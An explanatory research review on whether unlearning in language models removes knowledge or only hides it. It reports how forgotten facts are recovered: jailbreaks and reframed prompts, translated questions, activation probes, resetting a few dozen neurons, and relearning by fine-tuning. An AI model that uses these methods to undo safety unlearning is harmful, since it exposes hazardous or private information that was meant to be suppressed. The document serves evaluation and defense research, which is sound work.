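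"Refusal training" seems a more accurate description than "unlearning" for most of these pairs. The case for unlearning would be stronger if a model could no longer supply the harmful details even when a request for them stated a harmless purpose. SUITE includes a similar test for facts, with questions in French and Spanish, role-playing and other jailbreaks. After the models had unlearned the four topics in sequence, these questions raised the share of disclosed facts by at most two percentage points. This shows that the learned behaviour extends well beyond the wording of the training questions, but a model that still knew the facts and reliably refused to disclose them would get the same result.

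## 2025 to 2026: what retain scores do not show about remaining knowledge

A model can answer every retain question correctly and reply suitably to every sensitive question in a test while its weights still encode what Oda Brekke's father did. The original model with a good output filter is an example. The model is unchanged, so its retain scores don't drop, and the filter supplies the benign responses.

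### Harmless-looking questions that leak

The answer to a question about where Brekke got the idea for her first novel can reveal her father's profession, even though the question does not ask for it. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses TOFU to test a similar case, in which the question asks for a forgotten fact without naming the person (SUITE's indirect questions also omit the name). In the paper's example, the model should forget that the father of Hsiao Yun-Hwa, an invented Taiwanese author, is a civil engineer. A Llama model trained with RMU produced a meaningless string of words and numbers when asked directly, but answered correctly when asked about the career of the father of "a Taiwanese author known for leadership books". ECO, the guardrail that tries to recognise sensitive questions, leaked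 the same answer.

On indirect questions, RMU reduced leakage by 6.7% compared with the original model, and ECO reduced it by 11.2%. Kim and colleagues' method, CURE, reduced it by 69.2%.

CURE checks the answer instead of the question. The unmodified model writes a draft, and a keyword search uses the question and the draft to find the most similar entries in a stored list of forgotten facts. A small add-on to the model, the corrector, then checks whether the draft discloses any of these facts and rewrites it if so. If the draft mentions a civil engineer, the search can find the right entry even though the question never names the author.

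The corrector needs its own kind of retain data, which consists of drafts paired with facts that they do not disclose. From these it learns to leave a draft unchanged. It is also trained on drafts paired with forgotten facts that they do disclose, so that it learns to rewrite those drafts.

All the forgotten knowledge stays in the model, and Kim and colleagues' definition of unlearning allows this. For any question $x$ and any forgotten fact $k$, they require

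$$\Pr\big[y\in\mathcal Y(k)\mid x\big]\le\varepsilon$$

where $\mathcal Y(k)$ is the set of responses that reveal $k$ and $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance. The model's general ability must also stay about the same. One practical drawback is that the developer has to keep a list of the private facts for as long as the filter runs.

### Leaks from the retain-only model

A reduction in leakage is hard to interpret without comparison to a retain-only model, whose correct guesses also count as leakage. In the *Leak@k* experiments, NPO reduced leakage in single answers by 28%, but it removed 69% of the leakage above the retain-only model's level.

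Leaks are evidence of remaining knowledge only if they happen more often than they would with a model trained only on the retain data. But someone who has asked a company to stop disclosing a fact about them may want no leaks at all, and even a retain-only model does not meet that standard.

Some of these guesses come from facts that the model is supposed to keep. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) tested models on real encyclopedic facts and found that related knowledge, including facts the model was not confident about, can make unlearning much less effective even when the target fact seems to be gone. Retention and forgetting therefore conflict directly. For example, remembering the picked locks in Brekke's plots raises a model's retain score but also its chance of guessing her father's profession.

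### High forget quality, high recovery

Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (30 November 2026) presents a study of how well unlearning holds up when the question is changed. In the full paper, *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) compared six methods on TOFU using Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, then tried to recover the forgotten facts from four of the resulting models. Another language model wrote prompts that framed each question in eight different ways, and revised those that failed. A judge model scored each response from 0 to 1 for how much of the correct answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a recovery.

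These are the results for the task of forgetting two authors, which has 40 sensitive questions:

| Method | Forget quality | Model utility | Recovery, all prompts | Recovery, direct prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 0.500 | 72.8% | 77.5% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 0.497 | 74.7% | 80.0% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 0.484 | 75.3% | 80.0% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 0.495 | 84.3% | 82.5% |
| ICUL | 0.405 | 0.445 | not tested | not tested |
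| SPUL | 0.266 | 0.228 | not tested | not tested |

Unlearning lowered the recovery rate by only 3 to 15 percentage points from the unprotected model's 87.5%. AltPO trains the model to give plausible substitute answers, a form of benign response, but it did no better than NPO. ICUL and SPUL change only the model's input, and Gupta and colleagues left them out of the recovery test because their forget quality fell almost to zero on larger forget sets.

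Prompts that asked directly did at least as well as the average for three of the four methods, so elaborate prompts were not the main reason for the high recovery rates. The gap may be due more to forget quality itself, which compares the probabilities of prewritten answers rather than the model's replies.

The recovery rates probably overestimate remaining knowledge. Gupta and colleagues compare them with the unprotected model rather than with a retain-only model, which might guess some answers. Their main example asks where the author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born, and the model's answer, Kuwait City, could be guessed from his name. The judge also makes mistakes. A person who checked ten responses agreed with it on seven. In two of the other three, it had counted an invented answer as a leak, and in the third it had missed a real leak.

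Lucky guesses are unlikely to explain all the leaks, though, because the correlations between the four methods' leakage scores were weak (−0.02 to 0.29). If the same easy questions accounted for most of the leaks, the methods should have leaked on similar questions.

Translating the questions into seven other languages produced leaks in only 2.95% of responses. This test measured word overlap with the reference answer, so the figure is not comparable with the recovery rates. It may also be too low, because a word-overlap score can miss a correct answer if the reference is in another script, and Arabic, Hindi and Japanese had no measured leaks. In German the rate was exactly 10% for all four methods, which suggests that a few questions may have been easy to guess.

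### Reading answers from the activations

Testing replies can never rule out that some untried prompt would draw out the knowledge, so other researchers have looked for it inside the model. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) begin *Do LLMs Really Forget?* by proving that a model's activations can contain information that does not appear in its output. This is a separate paper from the 2025 one with the same main title.

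In its last step, a language model multiplies its final activations by a matrix, $W$, to give each possible next token a score, and converts the scores into probabilities. Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose the activations encode the father's profession along some direction $v$, and $W$ turns any movement along $v$ into an equal change in every score. Someone who can read the activations could then find the profession, but this encoding would have no effect on what the model writes.

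Reisizadeh and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions about noise,

$$I(S;Z\mid C)\le\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S)$$

Here $S$ is the sensitive content, $Z$ is the next token and $C$ is the text so far. The left side is the mutual information between $S$ and $Z$, which measures how much the token reveals about the content. $\mu_S$ is the average position along $v$ for each possible content, and $\varepsilon$ measures how unequally movement along $v$ changes the scores. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, the token reveals nothing about the content. The information about the content in the activations can still be large, because its lower bound does not depend on $\varepsilon$.

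The theorem shows only that knowledge could remain hidden in a model in this way. To test whether this happens in real models, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a small decoder, or probe, to produce answers from the activations at each layer. They trained it on one part of the forget set and tested it on the rest. One MUSE News question asks when Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. A model trained with NPO answered 2004 and one trained with SimNPO answered 2000, but for both models the probe at layer 28, three layers before the last, gave the correct answer, 2005.

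RMU had seemed robust when researchers used linear probes to choose between multiple-choice options, but probes that generated free text recovered a good deal of knowledge from the unlearned model's activations.

*ReLearn*'s fluent, vague answers do not guarantee that the knowledge has been removed either. *Suppression is not Deletion* used *ReLearn* and three other methods to try to remove outdated ways of using software libraries from models that write code. After unlearning, linear probes could still distinguish the outdated patterns from current ones.

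A trained probe may supply some of the knowledge it appears to find. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) proposes a principle of minimal information injection, under which a test should add as little new information as possible. Testing the probe on questions it was not trained on helps, but it could still learn what typical answers look like. Applying the same procedure to a retain-only model would show how much of the probe's success comes from guessing.

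Reisizadeh and colleagues also use probes in training. Their method, PARS, adds a loss that makes it harder for probes at several layers to recover the forgotten content. On TOFU, it reduced the chance of a leak among 64 answers by 82.7% and kept model utility comparable to that of other methods.

### A score for the depth of unlearning

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, use activation patching instead of training a probe. This method copies activations from one model into another while both process the same text. Here the receiving model is the full model, which was trained on the forget set, so it can use the forgotten fact if the copied activations contain it.

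Take the sentence "Oda Brekke's father was a locksmith". Lee and colleagues would first record the log-probability that the full model gives to "locksmith". They would then replace its activations at layer $l$ with those of the retain-only model and measure how far the log-probability falls, $\Delta_l^{\text{ret}}$. Repeating this with the unlearned model's activations gives $\Delta_l^{\text{unl}}$. Their score for one fact is equivalent to

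$$\text{depth}=\frac{\sum_l \min\big(\max(\Delta_l^{\text{unl}},0),\,\Delta_l^{\text{ret}}\big)}{\sum_l \Delta_l^{\text{ret}}}$$

The sums include only layers where $\Delta_l^{\text{ret}}$ is above 0.05, which indicates that the full model has knowledge there that the retain-only model lacks. Suppose there are two such layers. At the first, the retain-only activations lower the log-probability by 2.0 and the unlearned ones by 0.5. At the second, both lower it by 1.0. The depth score is then $(0.5+1.0)/(2.0+1.0)=0.5$. A score of 0 means the knowledge is intact, and 1 means the model has lost as much of it as retraining would remove.

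As a check, Lee and colleagues scored models trained on only part of the forget set. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama, a model trained without 10% of the set scored 0.153 and one trained without half of it scored 0.496, so the scores were close to proportional to the share left out.

They then compared this score with 19 other measures on TOFU's task of forgetting 20 authors. The table shows five of the 20 measures. The first column is the probability that a measure correctly ranks two models when only one was trained on the forget set, so chance is 0.5. For the second column, they retrained the models on the forget set for one pass. A value of 1 means the unlearned models' scores changed by the same amount as the retain-only model's.

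| Measure | Detects training on the forget set | Stability after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Depth score | 0.971 | 0.900 |
| Logit lens | 0.927 | 0.812 |
| Truth ratio | 0.947 | 0.234 |
| ROUGE | 0.722 | 0.203 |
| ROUGE with jailbreaks | 0.757 | 0.183 |

The logit lens uses the model's own output layer to convert activations at earlier layers into words.

For each measure, the stability test included only models that the measure classed as unlearned and that had kept at least 80% of the full model's utility. All of them would therefore have passed a test of both forgetting and retention. But the low figures for truth ratio and ROUGE show that many of these models responded to retraining quite differently from a model that had never learned the facts.

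A low depth score is stronger evidence than a high one. If the full model can still use the unlearned model's activations to predict "locksmith", the knowledge must be there. But scrambled activations would also make that prediction less likely, so a high score could reflect either disruption or removal. Lee and colleagues found that depth varies with the type of prompt even within one method, so a model's average can hide facts that are still easy to recover.

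For refusal training, Krishnan and colleagues' biography completions are more direct evidence that the knowledge remains.

### Anthropic's study of 23 unlearned models

The depth score requires a retain-only model, which does not exist for hazardous knowledge that a model picked up from ordinary web text. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) instead studied individual neurons in publicly available models that had unlearned WMDP's cybersecurity material. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the model's activations, in proportion to how active the neuron is. They concluded that most of the unlearning methods "appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it".

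A Chinese news report, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), describes tests of 23 unlearned models. Some scored close to guessing on the usual multiple-choice test. The researchers then removed the answer letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the four answers. Fourteen of the models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

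That is well above chance, but some of the difference may come from general knowledge of computing, which a developer would want to keep. The other nine models may still have the knowledge, since disrupted activations can change the ranking even if the knowledge remains.

According to 新智元, the study found two main ways in which training hides answers. In some models, cybersecurity text acts as a trigger that disrupts internal computation. The methods that appeared most successful on the usual test worked this way. With the unlearning methods gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR, the model seems to compute the answer in its middle layers and suppress it shortly before the output. In several models, returning a few dozen of roughly 460,000 neurons to their earlier state restored some suppressed answers to first place.

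Retain questions are more likely to reveal a trigger than to reveal suppression near the output. A trigger should also disrupt harmless questions that contain the triggering words, as happened when Thaker and colleagues added "SARS-CoV-2" to exam questions. Suppression near the output can leave every retain question unaffected, even those close to the forget set.

The neuron studies also suggest why removal is difficult. In one Llama model, the same neuron contributes the word "John" to answers about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. Deleting it to remove the first answer could damage the second. Most of the individual facts tested depended on 44 to 273 neurons.

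### Relearning

More training can also reveal whether knowledge remains. In 2024, Deeb and Roger simulated an attacker who has some of the facts that a model should have forgotten. They fine-tuned the model on those facts, then tested it on others that could not be inferred from them. Accuracy on the tested facts returned to 88% of its pre-unlearning level, according to 新智元. Since the fine-tuning did not include these facts, the model must have kept most of them.

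Even training on harmless data can bring back unlearned knowledge. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) retrained unlearned models on ordinary instructions and responses, and found that widely used methods were vulnerable to this as well as to retraining on private data. Its explanation is that unlearning creates "spurious unlearning neurons", which counteract the knowledge without erasing it, so later training can restore the knowledge just by weakening them.

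So a developer could undo unlearning by accident in a routine update. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* links this risk to questions with the same sentence form as the forgotten ones, the kind that Chang and Lee found useful as retain data. Examples that protect other knowledge during unlearning may therefore revive the forgotten knowledge if a developer trains on them again later.

### Is suppression enough?

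For some purposes, it may not matter whether the knowledge is still in the model. If a company runs the model on its own servers and shows users only the replies, users cannot read the model's activations or restore its neurons. Someone who asks a chatbot company to stop disclosing her father's profession may be satisfied if it never appears again. A filter such as CURE also leaves the model's other abilities intact, and the developer can add facts to the filter's list without more training.

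But this argument requires the suppression to work on every question a user might ask, and Gupta and colleagues recovered most answers using prompts alone. Some methods resist such prompts better, as JensUn++ did under SUITE's jailbreaks. If a model refuses questions about one narrow fact but answers all the neighbouring ones normally, the refusal can also reveal what the developer removed.

Suppression protects much less when a developer releases the model's parameters, because anyone can then remove a filter or fine-tune the model. For hazardous knowledge in an open model, a high retain score and a low WMDP score are therefore poor evidence of safety. A hosted model is safer, but its developer would need to repeat the forgetting tests after each update.

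Developers who want to demonstrate actual removal also have no agreed test. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) finds that no standard evaluation reliably distinguishes suppression from forgetting, and that no standard benchmark tests a model against an attacker who has its parameters and adapts to the unlearning method. Whether suppression would satisfy a legal demand for erasure may depend on whether the law covers the data stored in a model or only what the model discloses.
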